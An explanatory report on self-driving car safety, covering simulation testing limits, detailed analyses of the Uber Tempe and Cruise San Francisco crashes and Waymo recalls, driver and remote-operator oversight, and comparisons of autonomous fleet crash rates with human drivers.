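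In simulation, engineers can vary a recorded lane closure by moving the cones, adding rain or making the lorry ahead brake. *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* reports that Waymo varied its own vehicle's behaviour, other people's actions and the surrounding conditions in this way before it opened freeway rides. Its vehicles still drove into work zones a few months later. Part of the problem is that there are too many combinations to test. A scene with ten features and ten settings for each has ten billion versions, and at one second per version a thousand computers would need almost four months to run them all. Engineers have to test a sample or use a program that searches for the versions their software handles worst.

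Developers can also use generative models to create camera images and lidar readings of scenes that nobody has recorded. This is an easy way to produce a thousand scenes of flooding at night. But if the artificial water doesn't reflect laser pulses as real water does, the software will learn to recognise the wrong thing.

None of these methods can eliminate every condition the car cannot handle, because there are usually many more kinds of very rare event than of moderately rare ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 kinds of hazard each turn up once in 100 million miles, and 10,000 kinds each turn up once in a billion. A fleet that drives 6 million miles a week will at first meet about 120 new kinds a week. Suppose also that its engineers fix every kind perfectly the first time it appears. After 50 weeks and 300 million miles, about 50 of the more common kinds and 7,400 of the rarer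 ones remain, and the fleet still meets around 47 new kinds a week.

Real fleets face harder conditions than that because they expand into new cities, road users change their habits, and a software update can bring back a problem that engineers had already solved.

So the fallback has to work for hazards that developers did not anticipate, and they can test for that directly. They can remove every flood from the training data, show the software a flood, and check whether it flags the scene as unfamiliar and stops somewhere sensible. Repeating the test with fallen power lines, livestock and street parades would give a regulator some idea of how the car will handle other unanticipated hazards.

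## What have crashes shown about errors in perceiving the scene?

Several of the crashes developers have learned most from involved ordinary people or objects, such as a woman pushing a bicycle, a pole and a gate. In most of these crashes, the sensors detected the person or object, but the software then misjudged what it was, where it would go or how much it mattered.

### Tempe, March 2018

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An automated driving system (ADS) was driving the car, a modified Volvo XC90, while a test driver sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The road was dry and had street lighting. According to the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the Volvo's radar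 first detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the Volvo's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and driving along the next lane |
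| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane; the ADS plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane, with no room left to steer round; the ADS holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The ADS sounds an alarm and plans to slow gently |

The ADS used an object's label and previous positions to predict where it would go. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded those positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no known direction of travel. It assumed that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber had made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A simple record of her positions would have shown her moving towards the Volvo's lane, whatever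 her label.

The software also delayed braking. If preventing a collision required decelerating at more than 7 m/s², or increasing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³, the ADS delayed that braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the test driver took over. It did not alert her when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. After the delay, the ADS braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

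The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of each limit's effect. If the Volvo had braked at a full 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit Herzberg at about 18 mph instead of 39 mph, with a fifth of the energy. But removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little, because Uber also limited how fast the braking force could build, and the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. To stop in time within all its limits, the Volvo would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, more than three seconds after the radar first detected her.

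The test driver was watching a video on her phone, which she had put low in the centre console, according to Fortune (2019). She looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

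The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its test drivers and a lack of measures to keep them attentive. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. That left the test driver as the only protection in an emergency, and the alarm gave her a fifth of a second's warning.

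After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake hard even when it can't avoid a collision. Both are sound rules for any planner. Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. The engineers knew which crash the software had to avoid, so this result is limited evidence of how it would perform in others.

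### San Francisco, October 2023

Cruise (2024) published two reports it had commissioned on its crash of 2 October 2023. The engineering firm Exponent analysed what the robotaxi did, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company told officials. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both reports.

At about 9.29 p.m., a woman began crossing 5th Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. An empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan beside it had just set off towards her on a green light. The robotaxi's software correctly predicted that she would be out of its lane before it arrived, so the car sped up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in the lane. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

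She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi's software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it used those predictions only to check whether either would enter the robotaxi's path.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi starts to lose track of her |
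| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. The second conclusion seems inconsistent with Exponent's own figures. When the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was travelling at 17.6 mph, about 23 metres from where it later hit her. Under the European Commission's braking assumptions, it needed about 7 metres to stop. A car programmed to brake whenever someone is hit in the next lane would have stopped well short of her.

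Exponent traced the second movement to two errors. First, the car's bodywork hid all but the woman's raised leg from the lidar, and the collision software wrongly recorded a side impact. The car would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but Cruise had programmed it to pull over to the edge of the road after a side impact. Second, the robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the position as a place to stop.

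The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not connect them with a person. The car stopped only because one wheel was turning differently from the others, which triggered a fault response. Otherwise, Koopman notes, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres). Remote staff in Arizona connected within about five seconds, by which time the car was already moving.

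### Stay still until everyone is accounted for

According to NHTSA, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 because their software could make them pull over after a collision when they should have stayed still. EU law already required an automated vehicle to stop after a crash and not resume normal operation until its own checks or a human operator had confirmed that it was safe.

That duty might not have protected the woman. The Cruise robotaxi did stop, but its software then wrongly cleared it to move. A manufacturer could also argue that pulling over is part of coming to a safe stop, not a return to normal operation. Koopman proposes a stricter rule that the car must know the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it, before it moves at all. He would also require it to wait briefly for remote staff after any collision.

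Cruise's software mistakenly let the car move after a side impact with a possible person. A better rule would keep the car still after any such impact until a human had checked the camera images. The software could have followed this rule without identifying the woman, because it already treated anything it hit, other than a motor vehicle or another large object, as a possible person. Stopping in a lane has its own risks, but moving can kill someone trapped underneath, so the rule should allow exceptions only for immediate dangers such as a railway crossing.

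Remote staff should also call emergency services whenever someone may be hurt. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did so, and a bystander made the call.

### What Cruise told officials

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging, including some who were about to brief regulators. Those employees planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and let it "speak for itself". Quinn Emanuel found that poor internet connections probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing the video clearly, and that Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud. City police and fire officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with the company, while journalists saw a shorter clip that left it out.

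Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, saying it had learned of the dragging from another agency. The chief executive, who had called the crash an edge case and kept the fleet running, resigned. Cruise also cut its workforce by 24 per cent.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. The firm's independence was limited. Smith (2024) notes that its clients included Cruise and Cruise's owner, General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. The investigators also did not interview the officials. Koopman recommends assuming that both commissioned reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

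Regulators could require a company to send them the complete recording and vehicle log within a day of any injury, so that they don't have to depend on its candour.

### A pickup, a pole and some chains

Waymo's recalls of 2024 and 2025 followed less serious collisions, none of which injured anyone.

| Recall filed | Vehicles | What they hit | Fault | Update completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | A pickup on tow | Wrong prediction of its movement | January 2024 |
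| June 2024 | 672 | A utility pole | Low "damage score" and a gap in the map | June 2024 |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Gates, chains and similar barriers | Poor detection or a poor response | December 2024 |

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo vehicle wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and touched it, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. An operator could make repeat collisions less likely by alerting nearby vehicles as soon as one of its vehicles hits something.

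On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo vehicle drove into a pole in a Phoenix alley. Its speed was 8 mph, according to *NHTSA SGO crash report*, Platform Aeronaut's copy of a federal crash report. The car had detected the pole, but Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) explains that the software had given it a low damage score and that the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface. A planner needs such a score because a car that braked for every plastic bag would endanger the traffic behind it. But the score is safe only if the software reserves low values for things it has positively identified as harmless and treats every other solid object as something it must not hit.

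In his blog post *The Waymo utility pole crash* (Safe Autonomy, 2024), Koopman asks how a low score for utility poles got through reviews, simulation and road tests. He suggests that the car would have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble, and that the fault appeared only because it was pulling over. Testers therefore need to combine each type of object with each type of manoeuvre.

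Waymo's vehicles hit gates and chains over a longer period. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, citing seven such collisions since December 2022, and Waymo later told the agency of nine more. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) says that the company had already identified the problem and was working on it. By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, it had counted 109 crashes of various kinds and one injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) quotes NHTSA as saying that several of the incidents involved "clearly visible objects".

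Waymo reported no cause in the cause field of any of the three recall filings. The defect descriptions give some explanation, but an outsider can't tell how many of the 16 barrier collisions happened because the vehicle failed to detect the barrier and how many because it responded badly to it.

### Which errors keep coming back?

These crashes involve five kinds of error, and one crash can involve several.

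| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missed object | Probably some of the gates and chains |
| Wrong class | Herzberg labelled a vehicle, then a bicycle |
| Wrong prediction | The towed pickup; the woman and the Nissan in San Francisco |
| Wrong cost for hitting something | The utility pole |
| Wrong picture of what has just happened | Cruise's "side impact" |

Thin obstacles still cause collisions. In San Francisco, Waymo vehicles hit fallen utility lines at 9 mph in January 2025 and at 14 mph in February, according to crash reports reproduced by Platform Aeronaut. Another of these reports covers a crash in Los Angeles in July 2025, seven months after Waymo had finished its update for gates and chains. A Waymo car stopped for a closed barrier arm and then drove into it at low speed. The car had evidently detected the barrier, so its error was deciding to move again.

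Errors in how the software weighs or prioritizes what it detects are prominent in the more serious recalls since then. Waymo's vehicles detected school buses and flood water but gave too little weight to stopping for them, and some of their failures in freeway work zones had a similar cause. The November 2026 recall again involved a wrong picture of recent events, after something briefly hid a traffic officer from view. In none of these filings did the company blame a label that kept changing, as the software's label for Herzberg did. That is weak evidence that developers have solved the problem, since companies choose how to describe their own defects.

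Changing a system so that it misses fewer hazards can also make it react to hazards that aren't there. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) covers an investigation of 258 vehicles for unexpected hard braking that led other drivers to run into them. Uber had added its one-second delay to prevent that kind of braking. Regulators should therefore ask for the rates of both false alarms and missed hazards.

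### Would more sensors or larger models prevent these crashes?

The Tempe crash offers some of the best evidence for lidar and radar. They detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, while the camera recordings show her only from about two seconds before it, starting with her shoes. The Volvo was then about 38 metres away and could have stopped in time with full braking, but only if the software had recognised a person almost at once from the little that was visible. The comparison may understate what cameras can do, since NTSB investigators found that visibility at the site was considerably better than it appears in the recordings.

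But the Volvo had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it still hit her. Volvo's own emergency braking, which used only a camera and radar, avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations of the crash and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulations and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they don't show that a camera would have detected her in the dark. They do suggest that a system with fewer sensors but a better braking rule could have done better.

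In the San Francisco crash, the camera showed the woman's legs, while the bodywork hid most of her from the lidar. A sensor under the car might have detected her, which is a good reason to add one to cover that blind spot.

Lidar also has trouble with thin objects. Beams 0.2 degrees apart vertically are 7 centimetres apart at 20 metres, so a horizontal chain can fall between them. Cameras can help if there is enough light and contrast. Each type of sensor covers some of the other's weaknesses, which is a reason to use both rather than cameras alone. But no sensor could have corrected the pole's damage score. Waymo fixed all three of its object recalls with software, plus a new map for the pole, which suggests that the existing sensors were collecting most of the information the software needed.

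The argument for larger models is that engineers wrote some of the worst rules by hand. A network trained on long sequences of sensor data does not have to discard an object's past when its label changes, and it might learn how a towed vehicle moves from examples that no programmer would have thought to list. Uber's revised software handled the Tempe crash better, but Uber had changed both how it combined sensor data and how it braked, so the improvement is not evidence for or against larger models.

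Cruise's software gives reason to doubt that larger models and more driving data would be enough to prevent such crashes. It already used deep learning to predict how people would move, and the robotaxi accelerated towards the woman because the software predicted that she would clear the lane. Her later fall from the Nissan was so unusual that even a much larger set of driving recordings might contain nothing like it. A larger model could still have recognised her legs in the camera image, but the car would have stayed still only if its makers had also programmed it not to move when a person might be underneath.

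Developers could test both remedies by replaying these crashes with one change at a time. They could add a simulated sensor without changing the software, or swap in a larger model without changing the sensors or braking rules. They would also need to vary each scene, such as by changing the walking speed, replacing an adult with a child or moving a chain to another height, so that the software could not pass just because it had learned the original crash.

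## Can a human being serve as the safeguard?

Uber's test driver in Tempe was there to correct the software's mistakes, but she was watching a video when the software made a fatal error. Companies still use three kinds of people to back up software: Level 2 drivers, who watch constantly; Level 3 drivers, who take over on request; and remote workers, who advise a driverless vehicle or, at Tesla, may steer it.

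### Why drivers stop watching

People are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand and report its occasional double jumps. The volunteers missed more jumps after the first half hour.

A Level 2 driver also learns from experience that looking away is usually safe. If a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 50,000 miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with it will go about four years, on average, before the first one. By then, the driver may have glanced at a phone thousands of times without anything going wrong.

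Better software can therefore make the car and driver together less safe. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a system makes 100 mistakes in a million miles that the driver must correct, and drivers miss 1 per cent of them, causing one crash. If engineers cut the mistakes to 10, but drivers trust the system more and miss 20 per cent of them, there will be two crashes. The improvement reduces crashes only if drivers miss fewer than 10 per cent of the remaining mistakes.

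### The Autopilot investigation

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. That time was at least five seconds in 59 crashes, and at least ten in 19 of those. Yet in 82 per cent of the 135 crashes with data on braking, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

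These drivers had satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention. NHTSA called the company an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks with software that drivers could use so freely. Autopilot also discouraged drivers from helping to steer. If a driver turned the wheel to adjust the car's path, Autopilot stopped steering, whereas rival systems paused and then resumed. In 55 crashes, the driver appeared to have turned off Autopilot's steering without realising it while the cruise control stayed on.

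The investigation doesn't show whether driving with Autopilot is more dangerous than driving without it. Tesla learns mainly of crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, so the true crash rate is uncertain. Crash records also leave out cases where a driver looked up and braked in time.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, covering every model with Autopilot, to add stronger controls against misuse. By January 2026 almost 99 per cent had received the remedy, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Whether the remedy worked is much less clear. Four months after the recall, NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) opened a new inquiry, citing 20 crashes of updated cars. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it, so the drivers who most needed it could avoid it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall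 fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that when NHTSA's testers obscured the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. No outcome of the inquiry is publicly known.

### Who was to blame in Key Largo?

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Autopilot near his home in Key Largo, Florida. He pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road and took the car to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two pedestrians, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

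The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the undisputed facts. The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but gave no audible warning and did not brake. McGee accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed. He knew it was his job to stop there, but testified that he also expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

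In the three months McGee had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted his access.

The judge held that McGee's admission that he drove unsafely did not automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, 2025). A jury then assigned him 67 per cent of the fault and Tesla 33 per cent. Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages (Marquette Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

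In July, the Washington Legal Foundation supported Tesla's appeal by arguing to the Eleventh Circuit that the company had done nothing reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages (*WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). In September, Tesla settled a lawsuit over a fatal 2023 crash into a parked fire truck before it reached a jury (Lambert, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, 2026).

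The jury's percentages apply to one crash, and engineers can't use them to decide how to divide the work between car and driver. The strikeouts are more useful because they show that a warning system can repeatedly and correctly identify an inattentive driver without protecting anyone. A week-long lockout would have been much harder for McGee to ignore than one he could clear by shifting into Park.

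Some drivers override a system that might otherwise have behaved safely. The NTSB found that a Tesla driver who crashed into a Texas house and killed a 76-year-old woman had fully pressed the accelerator, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

### What driver monitoring misses

Carmakers check drivers' attention in two main ways. A sensor in the steering system can detect the slight force of a hand on the wheel, but a driver can keep a hand there while reading a message. A camera facing the driver can estimate where the head and eyes are pointing. Ford uses a camera for BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. The first warning comes after the driver has looked away for five continuous seconds. At 75 mph, a car travels 168 metres in that time.

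Two fatal crashes in 2024 exposed gaps in this method. In San Antonio, a Ford on BlueCruise hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph and killed its driver. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives the Ford driver's glances over the last five seconds:

| Looking at | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.6 |
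| Road | 0.4 |
| Central screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

Each glance at the road reset the timer, so the system classified him as attentive. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. He had received two warnings in that time, the second of them eight seconds before the crash.

Eight days later in Philadelphia, a driver impaired by alcohol hit two stopped cars at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing their drivers. The monitoring system recorded her as looking towards the windscreen, but she was probably using a phone. She appears to have held it at the top of the steering wheel, where the system could not distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road.

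Neither Ford braked by itself. The NTSB concluded that the cars' emergency braking probably could not handle a stationary vehicle approached at highway speed at night. The drivers were therefore the only protection against a hazard that the cars were poorly equipped to detect.

The NTSB recommended that Ford add up short distractions over a longer period and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same line of sight. Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, already requires cars to detect repeated short glances away from the road to earn its top ratings. Such detection would probably have caught the San Antonio driver, but a camera can't reliably detect whether a driver looking at the road is also thinking about it.

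### How long does a handover take?

A Level 3 driver doesn't have to watch the road, but needs time to put down a book, look around and work out what is happening. Eriksson and Stanton measured this delay in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). They had 26 people ride in a simulator at 70 mph, sometimes while reading, and asked them to resume control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they weren't reading and 6 seconds when they were, but the slowest response took almost 26 seconds. At 70 mph, a car travels about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and 800 metres in 26.

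In another simulator study, *Take Over!* (2013), Gold and colleagues compared warnings of five and seven seconds. Drivers with the shorter warning decided sooner, but their responses were generally worse. Simulators probably understate the problem in one respect, because participants know that researchers are observing them and may expect a request to take over, while a commuter who has had no request for months has less reason to be ready.

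UN Regulation 157 normally gives a Level 3 driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. The car can often give that much notice of a motorway exit or a change in the weather, but not of a sudden obstacle. In Tempe, Uber's sensors first detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. A Level 3 car therefore has to deal with emergencies itself. It also has to stop safely if the driver has fallen asleep. If it can do both, the driver's main job is to continue the journey beyond the system's limits.

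### Advice and remote driving

A remote worker who gives advice might confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a way round a lorry, but the ADS still drives the vehicle. In remote driving, the worker steers, brakes and accelerates over a mobile network.

Waymo told the US Senate that it had not used remote driving, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). Specially trained staff can prompt a stuck Waymo vehicle to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles, but the company said they had done this only in training. Tesla lets its staff drive remotely at up to 10 mph.

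Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA include these three collisions under remote control.

| Date and place | What the remote driver hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | A construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | A hidden tree stump | 2 mph |

In all three crashes, the remote driver was assisting a car that had stopped or needed help with its route. An employee in the car had minor injuries after the July crash, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes—and the Humans Involved*. Tesla doesn't publish how often its staff drive remotely, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for remote driving.

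Counting only the reports' standard fields can also be misleading. Platform Aeronaut's copy of the January report lists the ADS as "Verified Engaged", but the written account describes a remote worker taking control after the ADS had stopped. A count based on that field would attribute the crash to the software.

### What the companies would not tell the Senate

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American developers about their remote staff. His office published the results in March as *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't tell whether a fleet needs a person once a month or several times an hour.

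The companies were more open about where their staff work. Half of Waymo's remote workforce is overseas, and the company had told a Senate hearing that it had staff in the Philippines. Waymo requires those workers to hold a local driving licence, but not an American one. The other six companies use no overseas staff.

Most of the companies also gave figures for latency, the delay in sending information between the vehicle and the worker.

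| Company | Average one-way delay, milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 |
| Motional | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. May Mobility's worst-case delay was 500 milliseconds, and Zoox's was 333. Aurora and Tesla gave no estimates. Given the danger, Tesla's figures would have been particularly useful.

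Transmission delay matters much less when the worker only advises a stationary vehicle. With a delay of 250 milliseconds each way, a vehicle under remote control at 10 mph would travel 2.2 metres before it received a response to what its camera had seen, even if the worker reacted instantly, while a stationary vehicle would only lose half a second. For the stationary vehicle, it matters far more how long the worker takes to answer the request and understand the scene, and whether the answer is right.

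The companies assured Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. His office doubted this because a Waymo vehicle had passed a school bus after relying on a remote worker's wrong answer. Software can reject advice only if it has independent evidence that the advice is wrong and gives that evidence enough weight.

Staffing figures are scarce, and Markey's report includes no ratio of workers to vehicles. Cruise told CNBC in November 2023 that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and its chief executive said the cars received help 2 to 4 per cent of the time. At those rates, 20 cars would keep an average of 0.4 to 0.8 assistants busy. One assistant would have some spare capacity on an ordinary day, but not if most of the cars needed help at once.

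### A thousand cars and one question

In this invented example, 1,000 cars each request help once an hour, and each request takes a worker 30 seconds. The average number of busy workers is

1,000 × 30 ÷ 3,600 = 8.3

A company that employed only eight workers would fall steadily behind. Even nine would often be too few, because requests don't arrive at regular intervals. If requests arrive at random and calls vary widely in length, as queueing theory usually assumes, the average wait would be about 34 seconds with nine workers and 1.4 seconds with twelve.

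But suppose a power cut makes all 1,000 cars request help within five minutes. To keep up, the company would need

1,000 × 30 ÷ 300 = 100 workers

Twelve workers would take almost 42 minutes to answer everyone. A company that kept 100 on duty would have about 92 of them idle on a normal day. Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut came from the same kind of surge. Borrowing workers from other cities helps only if those cities are quiet and the network still works.

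### Which duties can a person carry?

The time available and the cost of a late or wrong answer should decide which duties go to a person.

| Duty | Who should carry it |
|---|---|
| Braking for a person or stopped vehicle | The vehicle |
| Reaching a safe stop when nobody responds | The vehicle |
| Resuming control at a planned motorway exit | A driver, with at least ten seconds' notice |
| Interpreting an unusual road closure | A remote worker, while the vehicle waits somewhere safe |
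| Talking to passengers, police or firefighters | A remote worker |
| Moving a stuck vehicle | A remote worker at walking pace, or staff at the scene |

Drivers of Level 2 cars remain responsible for emergencies that the software misses, so these cars don't fit this division. Makers can reduce the danger with better monitoring, lockouts that persist after a restart, and limits on where the system works. They should also keep emergency braking on whenever the system is steering, which Ford did not require.

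A vehicle under remote control should also keep checking for obstacles and stop before hitting any that it detects. That might have prevented the collisions with the fence and the barricade, though perhaps not the one with the hidden stump.

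## Are deployed autonomous vehicles safer than human drivers?

On ordinary city streets, Waymo's vehicles have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do on average. Studies using different methods, including an independent study, support this. The evidence does not yet show whether Waymo's vehicles are involved in fewer deaths, how they compare on freeways, or how safe any other company's driverless fleet is.

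### How many miles without a death?

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to prove itself. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet exactly that dangerous would have a 5 per cent chance of covering *n* miles without a death, where

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

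A fleet that drives that far without a death has therefore shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that it is no worse than human drivers.

Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles in its five main cities by the end of June 2026, according to its safety page. At 4 to 6 million miles a week, it passed 275 million within days and had probably reached 360 to 410 million by early December.

But the calculation requires a record with no deaths, and at least two people have died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless vehicles. With two deaths, the same test requires about 578 million miles. It also assumes a constant risk per mile, but Waymo keeps changing its software and adding new roads. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that the RAND researchers overlooked similar work in aerospace from almost 25 years earlier.

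Measuring a fleet's death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent. At 6 million miles a week, Waymo would take 28 years to drive that far.

### The deaths so far

The first death in a crash involving a fully driverless vehicle came on 19 January 2025 in San Francisco, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. An empty Waymo vehicle had stopped at a red light, with another car behind it. A human driver ran into them at high speed, causing a six-car pile-up that killed one person and injured five. Later that year, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle and died after another car hit the motorcycle, as Understanding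 AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reported. (The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had a test driver at the wheel.)

Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in either crash, but leaving the crashes out would make the comparison with human drivers unfair unless the human figures also left out drivers who were not at fault.

RAND's benchmark is also too strict because it counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, whereas a fleet's record includes every fatal crash that any of its vehicles is in. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, instead counted each human driver involved in a fatal crash. In the urban areas where Waymo operated, excluding freeways, drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895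 times in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles.

At that rate, a fleet would have six fatal crashes on average in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's published figures to June imply three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death, so at most three in that count were fatal. A fleet no better than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15 per cent of the time, and two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time. Waymo's record is therefore encouraging, but it falls short of the usual 95 per cent confidence standard. Waymo does not publish a separate result for deaths because it says it has not driven enough miles for one.

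### What Waymo's studies found

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can measure a fleet's injury rate sooner. In 2025 Kusano and other Waymo researchers published a peer-reviewed study comparing the company's cars, over 56.7 million driverless miles, with human drivers. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives the main results as 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries, 96 per cent fewer intersection crashes and 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes.

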